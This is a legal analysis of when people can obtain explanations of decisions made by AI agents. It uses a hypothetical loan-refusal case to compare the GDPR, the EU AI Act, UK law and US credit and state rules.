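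### Which of the agent's steps is the decision?

In the loan example, the automated decision is most obviously step 11, where the agent enters the refusal. After *SCHUFA*, an earlier output can also count as a decision. Whether the low score at step 9 counts makes little difference, because it came from the lender's own scoring model and the lender owes the explanation either way. It would matter if an outside company ran the sub-agent and returned an "employment stability" rating, and the lender's agent refused nearly everyone with a low one. The outside company would then probably be making automated decisions itself, and the applicant could ask both companies for reasons.

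The sub-agent actually replied only that her job ended on 31 March, which is a fact and not an assessment of her prospects. A court might well hold that the reply was not a decision, however heavily the agent relied on it.

However, the lender could not leave the mistake at step 6 out of the explanation, because the procedure "actually applied" runs from the application form to the refusal. If the lender wrote only that her score was too low, it would describe step 9 and hide the mistake.

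Agents also create a problem that credit scores do not, because many of their actions, such as asking an applicant for another payslip, have no significant effect by themselves. An agent could keep asking for documents until the applicant gave up, without ever recording a refusal. Article 22 applies only to decisions, and it is uncertain whether a court would find one here. The broad reading of "decision" in *SCHUFA* should help the applicant.

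### When a human approval counts

Article 22 does not apply if a person takes the decision, so a lender has a reason to put someone's name on every refusal, but a signature alone does not take a decision outside the article. Turki (2026), in *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*, describes a case in which four Uber drivers challenged the deactivation of their accounts after the company's systems had flagged suspected fraud. For three of them, the court found that Uber had not demonstrated meaningful human intervention. Uber had not heard the drivers, and it had not shown that its reviewers had enough information and authority to change the outcome. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, attributes an €825 million fine on Uber to automated decisions under Article 22.

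EU data protection authorities take a similar view in their 2018 guidelines, which the Court of Justice cited on other points in CK's case. The authorities expect a reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision and to consider all the relevant data.

An employee who has to approve 300 of the agent's refusals in an eight-hour day has 96 seconds for each. More time might not help, because if the screen shows an income of zero and a low score, even a conscientious reviewer will approve the refusal. To make the approval meaningful, the lender would have to show the reviewer the sub-agent's reply next to the bank transactions, and accept it when the reviewer overrules the agent. The reviewer would also have to approve the refusal of the particular applicant, because signing off the agent's list of checks at step 2 only approves a plan.

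If the lender does all this properly, its refusals are no longer automated decisions, and the applicant loses her clearest right to an explanation. She can still get a copy of her data. The words "at least in those cases" in Article 15(1)(h) leave some room to argue that a controller owes an explanation in other cases too, but the Court's ruling concerned decisions within Article 22. Article 86 of the AI Act partly fills this gap, since it covers some decisions that people make based on a high-risk system's output.

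### What the lender would have to tell her

The lender would not satisfy paragraph 59 by sending the applicant the agent's activity log and leaving her to find the reasons herself, because a log is a detailed description of every step. Even for twelve steps, the log would probably include the agent's instructions, her whole credit file, hundreds of bank transactions and pages of reasoning trace, with the false entry on one line somewhere in the middle. The lender still needs the log to write a truthful summary and to answer a data protection authority's questions.

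The lender could give an adequate answer in a short email. It could tell her that its system compares income with repayments, that a check showed her job had ended on 31 March, and that the system therefore recorded her as unemployed with no income. It could add that she would have got the loan with a recorded income of at least €1,500 a month (an invented figure, like the rest of the case). This last statement is a counterfactual of the kind paragraph 62 accepts. Another counterfactual, such as that she would have succeeded with a guarantor, might be equally true, but she would learn nothing from it about the mistake.

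The applicant can also ask for the underlying data. The Court of Justice of the EU treated the credit profile D&B had generated as personal data that CK had a right to access. By the same reasoning, the entry "unemployed" is the applicant's personal data even though the agent created it, so she can ask to see it and then have it corrected under Article 16.

The words "actually applied" are particularly hard to satisfy for agents. Suppose the lender runs the application again in July to find out what happened in June. A language model can respond differently to the same input, so the second run may take different steps. If the lender explains the July run, it repeats D&B's mistake of explaining the wrong calculation.

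Under paragraph 61, the lender also cannot use the most likely excuse, that the agent is too complicated to explain. It has to say which of her data the agent used and how they led to the refusal, but it probably does not have to explain what happened inside the language model when the model read the sub-agent's reply as meaning "unemployed".

A lender that cannot say which data its agent used seems to be in breach, and should not let that agent refuse people. The Court did not have to consider a controller that does not know what its system did, because D&B had pleaded secrecy. A lender could be in that position if its supplier keeps the logs. The lender would be wise to secure access to them by contract, because the applicant's claim is against the lender.

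### The attempt to loosen Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify the EU's digital laws. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) reproduces the proposed wording of Article 22. The new wording would replace the right not to be subject to automated decisions with a rule that controllers may take such decisions only under the three existing exceptions. That alone might change little after *SCHUFA*. The more important change is to the contract exception, which would apply even if a human could have taken the decision instead. The Commission says its aim is legal certainty.

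At present the applicant can argue that an automated refusal was not necessary, because people can assess a €4,000 loan. Under the proposal that argument would no longer be enough. Turki reports on a study for the European Trade Union Institute in which Aida Ponce Del Castillo and Thomas Le Bonniec applied the proposed changes to earlier workplace cases. They conclude that Uber would have had a stronger case against the deactivated drivers, since it could have argued that automated fraud detection was necessary for its contracts with them. This conclusion follows quite directly from the proposal's wording, although a trade union institute is not a neutral party.

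The change would not remove the right to an explanation, because lawful automated decisions also trigger Article 15(1)(h). Another of the Commission's proposals may matter more to people who want reasons. It would let controllers refuse access requests, or charge for them, when someone abuses the right for purposes other than data protection. Turki gives the example of gathering evidence for an employment dispute. Six Uber drivers used access requests to find out how the company's systems affected their work, and in 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ordered Uber to disclose personal data and information about some of its automated decisions. Under the proposal, the loan applicant might have to argue about her motives before she received any information, though she would have a good case because the Court of Justice regards contesting the decision as the main purpose of Article 15(1)(h).

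Member states have resisted the proposed changes. According to *Assessment of the first draft*, by the network of digital rights groups EDRi, the Council's February 2026 draft dropped the rewrite of Article 22 entirely. It kept a narrower rule on access requests, under which the controller would have to show that the requester had an abusive intention. One of the draft's examples is a person who offers to withdraw a request in return for some benefit. EDRi still objects to adding the concept of abuse to the right of access.

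The Council settled its negotiating position on 21 October 2026, with Germany, Austria and Estonia voting against, as Rudl reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026). White's summary, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, mentions no change to Article 22. This is consistent with the February deletion but does not prove that it survived. Rudl expects the European Parliament to agree its position in February 2027. The two institutions can negotiate with the Commission only after that, and Article 22 applies as it stands until the negotiations finish.

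### The United Kingdom's replacement

The UK has already gone further than the Commission proposed. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK's version of the GDPR with new Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect in February 2026. A controller no longer needs to justify a significant automated decision under one of three exceptions. It can generally rely on any ordinary legal ground for processing data, including its legitimate interests, although strict rules remain for sensitive data. For example, a British lender would not have to argue that automated refusals are necessary for a contract.

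In return, the controller must have safeguards for every significant automated decision that give the person information about the decision and enable her to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. The Act defines an automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone applying that test must consider how far profiling produced the decision, and ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful involvement.

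The Act does not say how detailed the information about a decision has to be. People in the UK still have the right to ask about the logic involved. British courts may take *SCHUFA* and *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* into account but do not have to follow them, because both rulings came after the UK left the EU's legal order. Applicants in the UK therefore cannot be sure that a court would require an explanation of the procedure "actually applied", at least until British judges or the ICO's planned code address the point.

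## What does the EU AI Act require of deployers?

The GDPR applies to the lender because it handles the applicant's personal data, while the EU AI Act applies because of what the lender uses its agent for. Most of the Act's requirements apply before anyone requests a loan. The European Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*, says one reason for it is that people often cannot find out why an AI system did something, so they may struggle to tell whether it has unfairly disadvantaged a job applicant or benefit claimant.

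Apart from its bans, the Act's strictest requirements are those for high-risk systems. Most of these requirements do not apply to uses like the lender's until 2 December 2027, so the lender has until then to comply.

### When an agent is high-risk

Article 6 makes an AI system high-risk by one of two routes. The first is for regulated products that need an outside safety check, such as medical devices, and for AI that serves as a safety component in them. Agents are more likely to meet the second, Annex III, a closed list of uses in eight areas:

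- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
- education
- employment
- essential private and public services
- law enforcement
- migration and border control
- justice and democratic processes.

The listed uses include selecting job applicants, granting public benefits and assessing a person's creditworthiness. The loan agent does the last of these.

Whether a system is high-risk depends on what it is for, not how autonomous it is. A simple program that ranks CVs is high-risk. An agent that only does office administration is not, even if it can delete a company's entire customer database, and neither is the furniture shop's refund agent.

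On 19 May 2026, the European Commission published for consultation its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which interpret Article 6. The guidelines will not bind the courts, but they are the most detailed official treatment of how agents fit the high-risk categories. The lender could take its refusals outside Article 22 of the GDPR by giving a well-informed employee real power over them. Under the draft guidelines, it could not avoid high-risk classification in the same way, because a person's involvement does not change the system's purpose.

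Article 6(3) does let a provider exempt an Annex III system that meets at least one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting school applications by grade.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already finished, without changing the outcome.
- It detects patterns or deviations in past human decisions, such as a teacher's grading, and does not replace or influence those decisions without proper human review.
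- It does preparatory work for an assessment, such as finding the relevant legal provisions.

The provider makes this judgement itself, but must document it and register the system. A system that profiles people cannot be exempt. Profiling means evaluating personal aspects, such as someone's health or economic situation, by automated means. The loan agent does this when it works out what an applicant can afford, so it cannot be exempt.

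Under the draft guidelines, the software company could not avoid this by splitting the agent into sub-agents that fetch the credit file, check employment and do the arithmetic, then claiming that each performs only a narrow procedural task. Components that together materially influence a decision about a person count as one system, and the Commission names agentic systems as an example. A component can keep its exemption only if it is separable and does not contribute to the decision. The employment sub-agent would not be exempt, because its report that the applicant's job had ended contributed to the decision.

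The draft is not quite consistent on this point. Another paragraph can be read as denying the exemption to any component of an agentic system, whatever the system is for. A harmless duplicate-detector would then lose the exemption just because an agent used it, so the narrower version makes more sense.

### When someone puts a general-purpose agent to a listed use

Many companies buy agents that can do almost any office task. Whether such an agent is high-risk depends on its "intended purpose", which the Act defines by the provider's instructions, sales material and technical documentation. If a provider presents its agent as useful for everything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission would treat those uses as intended, especially where they are feasible and foreseeable. Terms of service that ban credit scoring would not help a provider whose advertisements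 show the agent scoring borrowers. The law firm Paul, Weiss (2026) expects this approach to put more liability risk on technology companies.

The lender has more duties if the provider has excluded such uses clearly and everywhere. Using the agent to assess loans then changes the agent's intended purpose, which makes the lender the provider of a high-risk system under Article 25. The lender would have to write the technical documentation and put the system through a conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the Act's requirements.

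The original provider normally has to help with this. Under the amendments in the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the AI omnibus, that help includes documentation, information about known failure modes, and access for testing. But the duty does not apply if the original provider clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. In that case, the lender could have a provider's duties for an agent it has no right to inspect.

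This seems reasonable as a deterrent, but it is harsher on a company whose employee once asks the office agent to rank forty job applicants. It is unclear whether a single request changes the agent's intended purpose, and the Commission has said it is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25. The loan example is simpler, because the software company built its agent for lending and so remains the provider.

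### The deployer's duties

*Article 26*, as published on the Commission's AI Act Service Desk, first requires the lender to take technical and organisational measures to ensure that it uses the agent according to the instructions for use. If the instructions list the agent as unsuitable for applicants with irregular incomes, the lender must ensure that it isn't used for them.

The lender must also assign human oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training and authority, and must support them. It is otherwise free to organise the work as it likes. Article 26 does not require a person to approve every refusal, so having an employee supervise the agent's work as a whole might be enough to comply if the provider's instructions allow it, though such oversight may not catch mistakes.

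The lender must also ensure that the input data is relevant and sufficiently representative, so far as it controls that data. This duty is awkward to apply to an agent that chooses its own inputs. The lender controls the questions on the application form and which databases the agent can reach, but the agent chose to ask a sub-agent about employment and to check no other source.

The lender must then monitor the agent. If it has reason to think that the agent presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights even when used as instructed, it must inform the provider and the market surveillance authority (the national regulator for the Act) without undue delay, and suspend the system. It must report a serious incident immediately, first to the provider. Under the Act, serious incidents include breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, so if the agent had been turning down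 applicants because of their ethnic origin, that would probably count.

It is less clear whether the lender has to report the applicant's case. One person wrongly recorded as unemployed may be an ordinary error, but the same error in the files of several hundred people who had just changed jobs looks much more like a reportable risk. If the lender has no other way to process small loans, suspending the system would stop them altogether, which gives it some reason not to search thoroughly for such errors. Banks and other institutions with internal governance duties under EU financial law fulfil the monitoring duty by complying with those rules.

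The lender must keep the logs that the agent generates automatically for a period that suits the agent's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. A financial institution keeps them with the records that financial law already requires. Six months is short, because an applicant refused in June who first complains in January may find that the lender has lawfully deleted the record of what happened. The duty covers only logs under the lender's control. If the software company stores them, it has a similar duty under Article 19.

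Two of the remaining duties are to inform people. Before using a high-risk system at the workplace, such as an agent that assigns tasks and rates performance, an employer must inform workers' representatives and the affected workers. Any deployer whose Annex III system makes or helps make decisions about people must tell them that they are subject to it. The article requires only this, but under Recital 93 the notice should also cover the system's purpose, the type of decisions it makes and the right to an explanation.

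Public authorities must also check that the system is registered in the EU's database, and must not use it if it isn't. All deployers must cooperate with the regulators.

### What the provider has to supply

A lender that bought its agent can do little of this alone, because it can keep logs only if the agent generates them and follow instructions only if the provider has written them. Articles 12 to 14 therefore place matching duties on the provider.

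Under Article 12, a high-risk system must be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The records must help people identify risks, monitor the system after sale and monitor its operation in use. Except for some biometric systems, the article does not list which events to record. It therefore does not specify whether the loan agent must record the sub-agent's exact reply or only that it consulted a sub-agent.

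Article 13 requires systems to be designed to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret their output and use it appropriately. The instructions for use must describe, among other things, the system's accuracy, its limitations, the foreseeable circumstances in which it could create risks, and how to collect and interpret the logs. They must also describe any technical capability to provide information relevant to explaining the output, but only "where applicable". A provider whose agent has no such capability can apparently omit this item, but the system must still meet the general transparency standard.

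Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively, with measures that suit its risks, autonomy and context. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, notice anomalies, override an output and stop the system. The article also mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. For the loan agent, the overseer needs a clear view of the evidence behind each refusal more than a stop button.

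### The fundamental rights impact assessment

Article 27 requires some deployers to assess how a high-risk system could affect people's fundamental rights before they first use it. It covers public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and anyone who uses AI to assess people's creditworthiness or to price their life or health insurance. A lender that uses an agent to assess creditworthiness is covered, but an ordinary private company that uses one to reject job applicants is not. This difference is hard to justify given what is at stake for the people affected.

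The assessment must describe how and how often the deployer will use the system, who is likely to be affected, what harm they could suffer, who will oversee the system, and what the deployer will do if harm occurs, including how people can complain. The deployer then notifies the market surveillance authority of the results. The AI omnibus lets the deployer refer to, or copy from, the data protection impact assessment that the GDPR may already require.

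This assessment is one of the few requirements in the Act that might have prevented the refusal. A lender that listed the groups its agent could harm might well have included people between jobs. But the results go to the authority rather than the applicant, and they would contain nothing about her own case.

### Article 50, which already applies

The transparency duties in Article 50 have applied since 2 August 2026, whether or not a system is high-risk, as the law firm Goodwin notes in *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026). They cover many more agents than Article 26 does but require much less.

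Article 50(1) is the central rule for most agents. It requires providers to design systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Paul, Weiss reports that the Commission's guidelines of 20 July 2026 use the average consumer as the standard for what is obvious. A notice buried in the terms and conditions is unlikely to be enough, and a long or sensitive conversation may need repeated reminders.

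This duty falls on the provider, so a shop that buys a customer-service agent is not directly responsible for it under the Act, though a shop that builds its own is. Article 50(2) also requires providers to mark AI-generated content in a machine-readable way. Deployers have their own duties if they use emotion recognition or biometric categorisation, or publish deepfakes or AI-generated text on matters of public interest. A company that lets an agent publish such text unreviewed would have to disclose that AI wrote it.

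None of these duties requires that people be given reasons for a decision. If the loan applicant had chatted with the agent, Article 50 would have required that she be told it was AI, but not why it turned her down.

### The dates after the omnibus

The AI omnibus, which postponed the high-risk rules, entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most of them were due to apply. The European Parliament and Council justified the postponement by citing delays in producing technical standards and setting up national authorities. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one harmonised standard, on quality management, in October 2026, and were still working on the rest.

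| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | The Act in general, including Article 50 |
| 2 December 2026 | Machine-readable marking by generative systems already on the market before August |
| 2 December 2027 | Chapter III, Sections 1 to 3 (including Articles 6, 12 to 14, 26 and 27) for Annex III systems |
| 2 August 2028 | The same sections for AI in regulated products |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

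Systems already in use may stay exempt for much longer. Under the amended Article 111(2), the Act applies to operators, including deployers, of a high-risk system that was on the market or in service before the relevant date only if the system's design changes significantly from that date on. So if the lender's agent is running in November 2027 and its design stays the same, the lender may never owe the Article 26 duties for it. Software companies often replace the language model inside an agent, and a replacement that changes how the agent assesses people ought to count as a significant change, though the omnibus does not specify this.

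### What Article 86 gives an affected person

The Act contains its own right to an explanation, in Article 86 (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*). A person has this right if a deployer has taken a decision about her on the basis of output from a high-risk system listed in Annex III. The decision must also have legal effects or affect her similarly significantly, in a way that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. Because the wording is "they consider", she does not have to prove the harm before asking for an explanation.

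The main difference from Article 22 of the GDPR is that Article 86 of the AI Act can apply even when a human made the decision. Suppose a recruiter has an agent rank 200 job applicants and invites the top ten for interview. The applicant ranked eleventh can ask for an explanation under Article 86, however carefully the recruiter considered the top ten. It is less clear how much the decision has to depend on the AI. The article requires only that the decision be taken "on the basis of" the output, but recital 171 refers to decisions based "mainly" on it. An employer who read all 200 CVs and only glanced at the ranking would cite the recital to argue that no explanation is owed.

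She can ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of two things. The first is the role of the AI system in the decision-making procedure. In the recruitment case, an honest answer would be that the agent read every CV and produced the ranking, and that no person opened hers. She could not have learned this from the reasons for her low rank, and it may show that the promised human oversight did not exist.

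The second is the main elements of the decision, for example that the job required a certificate which the agent did not find in her CV. The word "main" gives the deployer some choice, so the lender in the loan example might name only "insufficient income". The better reading is that the entry "unemployed" is also a main element, because the whole result depended on it, but no court has yet had to decide this. Article 86 does not require an account of the language model's inner workings, and it sets no deadline or form for the answer.

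Article 86 does not cover the critical infrastructure systems listed under point 2 of Annex III, which are safety components in road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. If an agent cuts power to a street to protect the grid, the residents cannot use Article 86 to ask why. EU or national law can create further exceptions.

Finally, Article 86 applies only to the extent that other EU law does not already provide the same right. The loan applicant would therefore have to use her GDPR right first. If an employee had made the decision, the applicant could turn to Article 86, but the EU's 2023 consumer credit directive might still come first because it entitles consumers to an explanation of creditworthiness assessments that involve automated processing. Article 86 will probably matter more in recruitment, education and public benefits,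 where a person often makes the final decision based on an AI system's recommendation.

### Does Article 86 apply yet?

The omnibus postponed only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, and the omnibus did not amend it, so on its face it has applied since 2 August 2026. The law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) stresses that the postponement does not cover duties outside Chapter III, though it uses the transparency rules as its example. But Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and Article 6, which determines which systems are high-risk, is in the postponed part.

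The applicant cannot use the Article 86 right to an explanation today, whether or not the lender's agent already counts as high-risk. Arguably it does if it is listed in Annex III, since a deployer can check that list without waiting for Article 6 to apply. But under Article 111(2), the Act would not yet apply to the lender, because the agent would be a high-risk system in service before December 2027. If the agent does not yet count as high-risk, Article 86 does not cover it.

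One weakness of this argument is that Article 111(2), read literally, would also release existing high-risk systems from Article 50. An existing recruitment chatbot would then not have to disclose that it is AI, although a lower-risk chatbot, such as one that sells pizza, would. Lawmakers are very unlikely to have wanted that. A court might therefore confine Article 111(2) to the duties in Chapter III, in which case Article 86 could already apply. Recital 39 of the omnibus gives some support for this reading, since it mostly concerns providers and the certification of their products.

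Neither the omnibus nor the Commission's draft guidelines settles the question. The more natural reading seems to be that Article 86 has no practical effect until 2 December 2027 and will still not cover many older systems after that. Until a court decides, a person who wants reasons for a decision should rely on the GDPR where she can and mention Article 86 as well.

### The call for guidelines

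BEUC, a federation of more than 40 national consumer organisations, asked for official guidance in BEUC's *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), published in January. It fears that without guidance the right will become a formality. Its main proposals are that:

- the guidelines explain how Article 86 fits with the GDPR and other EU law, so that consumers do not receive contradictory accounts
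- an explanation contain enough for a person to recognise a possible breach of the Act and complain to a market surveillance authority under Article 85
- deployers explain significant decisions without waiting for a request
- a deployer that thinks it owes no explanation give a reasoned refusal within a short, fixed time.

BEUC argues that the purpose of Article 86 should determine what an explanation contains, as the purpose of the GDPR right did in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. The argument is persuasive for the main elements of a decision. It is less persuasive when BEUC wants the explanation to show whether the deployer validated its system properly or used biased data, because Article 86 covers one decision and the system's role in it, not the deployer's general compliance.

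The third proposal also goes beyond the text of the Act. A right "to obtain" an explanation suggests that the person has to ask for it, and guidelines cannot create a new duty. Requiring deployers to give reasons for a refusal is the most useful of the four proposals, because otherwise they can simply not reply. BEUC accepts that legislation may be necessary if guidelines prove too weak.

The omnibus did not adopt the request. It added Article 26, but not Article 86, to the provisions on which the Commission must issue guidelines.

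### Which breaches carry a fine

Under Article 99, a deployer that breaches Article 26 or Article 50 risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two amounts, and the omnibus extended this rule to somewhat larger firms. National authorities generally impose these fines.

Articles 27 and 86 are not on the list. Member states must still set penalties for any infringement of the Act, so ignoring a request for an explanation may be punishable, but the amount depends on national law. A lender that deletes its logs too early could face a fine of millions, while one that keeps its logs but refuses to explain anything might face very little under the AI Act. The difference is smaller for automated loan refusals because the GDPR also provides for fines.

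The one exception is for companies supervised by the AI Office, part of the Commission. The Office can fine them for breaching any applicable provision of the Act, including those missing from the Article 99 list. The omnibus gave it exclusive power over most systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, but it supervises a deployer only if the deployer is also the provider or belongs to the same group. So if a model developer screened job applicants with its own agent and refused to explain a rejection, it could face the €15 million or 3% maximum once Article 86 applies. An employer that bought the same agent and did the same would face only whatever penalties its own country had set.

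## What must be explained under United States law, and how do other countries differ?

The United States has no general federal right to an explanation of an automated decision. It has older duties for particular sectors, and some states have begun to add their own. The duty for credit is the most developed. American lenders have had to tell borrowers why they were refused since the 1970s, while the EU AI Act's right to an explanation will probably have no practical effect before December 2027.

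Suppose the loan applicant lives in Denver, Colorado, and in June 2027 an American lender's agent makes the same mistake about her job.

### Adverse-action notices

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) bans discrimination in lending and requires lenders to explain "adverse action", such as refusing a loan, closing an account or declining to raise a credit limit. The lender must give the customer a statement of specific reasons or tell them how to get one. The detailed rules are in Regulation B, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) administers. A lender normally has 30 days from receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of its decision. The duty to explain applies whether a person or a machine made the decision, so a lender cannot avoid it by having an employee approve each refusal.

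Under Regulation B, the notice must state the principal reasons. The lender can't write only that the applicant failed to meet its internal standards or that her score was too low, because neither reason is specific enough. CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the official commentary on the rule, adds that the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender "actually considered or scored". Listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant. The lender does not have to say how or why a factor counted against her, so it can write "length of residence" without adding that she had lived at her address too briefly.

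Many lenders choose reasons from a standard list, and Regulation B includes sample forms with such a list. This works only if the true reason is on it. In the Denver case, the lender might tick "unable to verify employment", which sounds close, but the agent had concluded that the applicant had no job. An applicant who read the ticked reason might send a reference from her old employer, which would confirm the mistake.

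When a scoring system has many factors, the lender needs a way to decide which were the principal ones. The commentary accepts several methods. One compares the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who only just passed, and another compares them with the average for all applicants. The figures here are invented:

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average, people who just passed | Average, all applicants |
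|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0 | 25 | 35 |
| Credit history | 30 | 28 | 40 |
| Time at current address | 5 | 12 | 10 |

Income is the main reason under both methods, with a shortfall of 25 or 35 points depending on the method. The next is time at current address under one method (7 points) and credit history under the other (10 points). Both notices would be lawful, so even a simple scoring system has no single correct list of reasons.

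These methods are hard to apply to an agent because they need a fixed set of factors with points for each, and the agent's reading of the sub-agent's reply at step 6 had no points assigned to it. Regulation B classes any system for assessing borrowers as "judgmental" unless it is a statistically sound scoring system. For judgmental systems, the commentary refers to the factors reviewed by "the person making the decision", but in this case no person made it. The sensible reading is that the lender must report the factors its agent actually relied on, although the comment was plainly written with a loan officer in mind.

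If a lender combines scoring with judgement, the reasons must come from the part that the applicant failed. Our applicant failed the scoring at step 9, where the model's income input was zero. The lender could therefore argue that "income" is a complete answer, even though the mistake was made earlier. If the lender's rules instead automatically refused anyone without a job, the notice would have to mention unemployment, because the commentary requires a lender to disclose the specific factor behind an automatic denial.

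Another part of the commentary matters more for agents than it did for paper forms. If a customer asks a lender's chat agent whether she would qualify for a mortgage, and the agent evaluates her information and tells her that the lender would not approve one because of a past bankruptcy, the lender has denied an application and owes her a notice. Agents that hold thousands of such conversations could create thousands of these duties without anybody at the lender noticing.

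The commentary also limits how long a lender can leave an application undecided. If an applicant doesn't respond to an oral request for missing information, the lender must send a written request within 30 days of receiving the application. Article 22 of the GDPR may not apply to an agent that keeps asking for payslips until the applicant gives up. Regulation B handles this problem better because it requires the lender to decide or put its request in writing.

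### What the CFPB said about complex algorithms

The CFPB's *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022), a circular to the agencies that enforce the law, concluded that lenders had to give specific and accurate reasons for refusing credit even when their models were too complex for them to identify those reasons. Lenders could not use a model that prevented them from giving such reasons, and failing to understand their own methods was no defence.

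The circular also warns about software that explains a model's decision after it is made. Such explanations only approximate what the model did, so the lender must be able to check their accuracy, which may be impossible for the least interpretable models.

The next year, the Bureau advised that lenders may not rely on the checklist in the sample forms if its reasons don't accurately identify the real ones (CFPB, 2023). They also may not give broad reasons that obscure the real ones. On this view, a lender that knew its agent had recorded the applicant as unemployed should not have given the reason simply as "income".

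Neither circular is still in force. The CFPB withdrew both on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. The SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* describes the withdrawal as "not necessarily final" because the CFPB was still reviewing its guidance.

The withdrawal has a limited effect because ECOA, Regulation B and the official commentary still bind lenders, and the 2022 circular drew its conclusion almost entirely from them. None contains an exception for lenders that don't understand their own software. Under the note to the sample forms, ticking the nearest reason is still not enough if the lender didn't use that reason. The loss of the 2023 circular probably matters more, because the commentary is less clear about how much detail makes a reason specific. A lender that writes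 only "income" now has a better argument that this is specific enough than it had in 2024.

The Bureau has since weakened another part of Regulation B. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* lists three changes that took effect on 21 July 2026. None changed the notice duty, but one removed the "effects test", under which a lender could be liable for a neutral practice that disproportionately hurt a protected group. Congress had expected notices to discourage discrimination because lenders would know they had to explain their decisions. A notice can still reveal that a lender refuses people who have just changed jobs, but if most of those people belong to one ethnic group, that fact alone no longer supports a claim under Regulation B. However, PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports a Federal Reserve warning that employment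 and rent records can act as proxies for unfair lending practices.

### Where the lender got its information

The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) gives people rights over information that companies collect and sell about them. A lender's duties to a refused borrower under the Act depend on where the lender got its information. Under section 1681m, as printed in U.S. Code (2022), a lender that refuses credit based even partly on a consumer report must name the agency that supplied the report. It must also disclose any credit score it used and tell the applicant that she can get a free copy of the report and dispute its accuracy or completeness.

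The word "completeness" could help our applicant. If an outside company ran the employment sub-agent and regularly sold such checks to lenders, the company might count as a consumer reporting agency. She could then dispute its report for leaving out her new job, even though everything in it was true. If the lender had asked her old employer directly, she would have a right to learn only "the nature of the information", and only if she asked in writing within 60 days. If the lender ran the sub-agent itself on its own records, she would have no rights under this section.

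A lender cannot substitute the FCRA notice for the reasons that ECOA requires. The commentary to Regulation B says that disclosing the use of a credit report is not enough, and neither is listing the key factors that lowered a credit score. If the lender refused someone because of unpaid debts, it must give that as the reason.

The two duties also differ in who can enforce them. A borrower can sue for damages under ECOA. Section 1681m has a clause that leaves enforcement to public authorities, and most courts have read that clause as covering the whole section.

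FCRA also applies outside credit, for example to employers and insurers that use consumer reports. But if an employer has its own agent read CVs and buys no report on the applicants, federal law generally doesn't require it to tell rejected applicants why they were rejected.

### California's rules on automated decisions

California's privacy agency has written rules on "automated decision-making technology" (ADMT) under the California Consumer Privacy Act. Businesses must comply from 1 January 2027. The rules cover significant decisions about lending, housing, education, employment and healthcare, but only where the technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. They don't apply if a person knows how to interpret the output, analyses it with other relevant information, and has authority to change the decision.

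Suppose a large Californian retailer lets an agent reject job applicants without review. Its duties come in three parts:

- **Notice before use.** The retailer must explain why it uses the agent, what kinds of personal information affect the output, and what happens to people who opt out.
- **Opt-out.** An applicant can generally refuse to have the agent decide. But there are exceptions, including one for businesses that offer an appeal to a qualified person and another for hiring tools that work as intended and don't unlawfully discriminate.
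- **Access to the logic.** On request, the retailer must tell the applicant how the agent processed her information to produce its output about her, and how it used that output. It doesn't have to reveal trade secrets.

The access right is the most valuable of these. It covers what happened to one person's data, which is close to what the Court of Justice required in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. The exceptions to the opt-out will let many employers avoid offering one, even though it looks like the stronger right in the text.

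California's rules would probably not help our loan applicant if she moved to Los Angeles. They list lending as a significant decision, but the underlying privacy act exempts much of the information covered by FCRA and personal information covered by the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, the federal law on financial privacy. These exemptions cover most of what a lender holds about a borrower. The act also applies only to businesses above certain sizes. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) points out that many automated systems may fall outside California's rules for similar reasons, and describes the thresholds in California and Colorado as vastly different.

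AB 316, California's bar on the autonomy defence, is a separate law and gives nobody a right to reasons.

### Colorado's AI Act, which never took effect

Colorado passed the first comprehensive state law on high-risk AI in May 2024. It would have required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, and deployers to carry out annual impact assessments. Deployers would also have had to state the principal reasons for an adverse decision, including how and how much the AI contributed.

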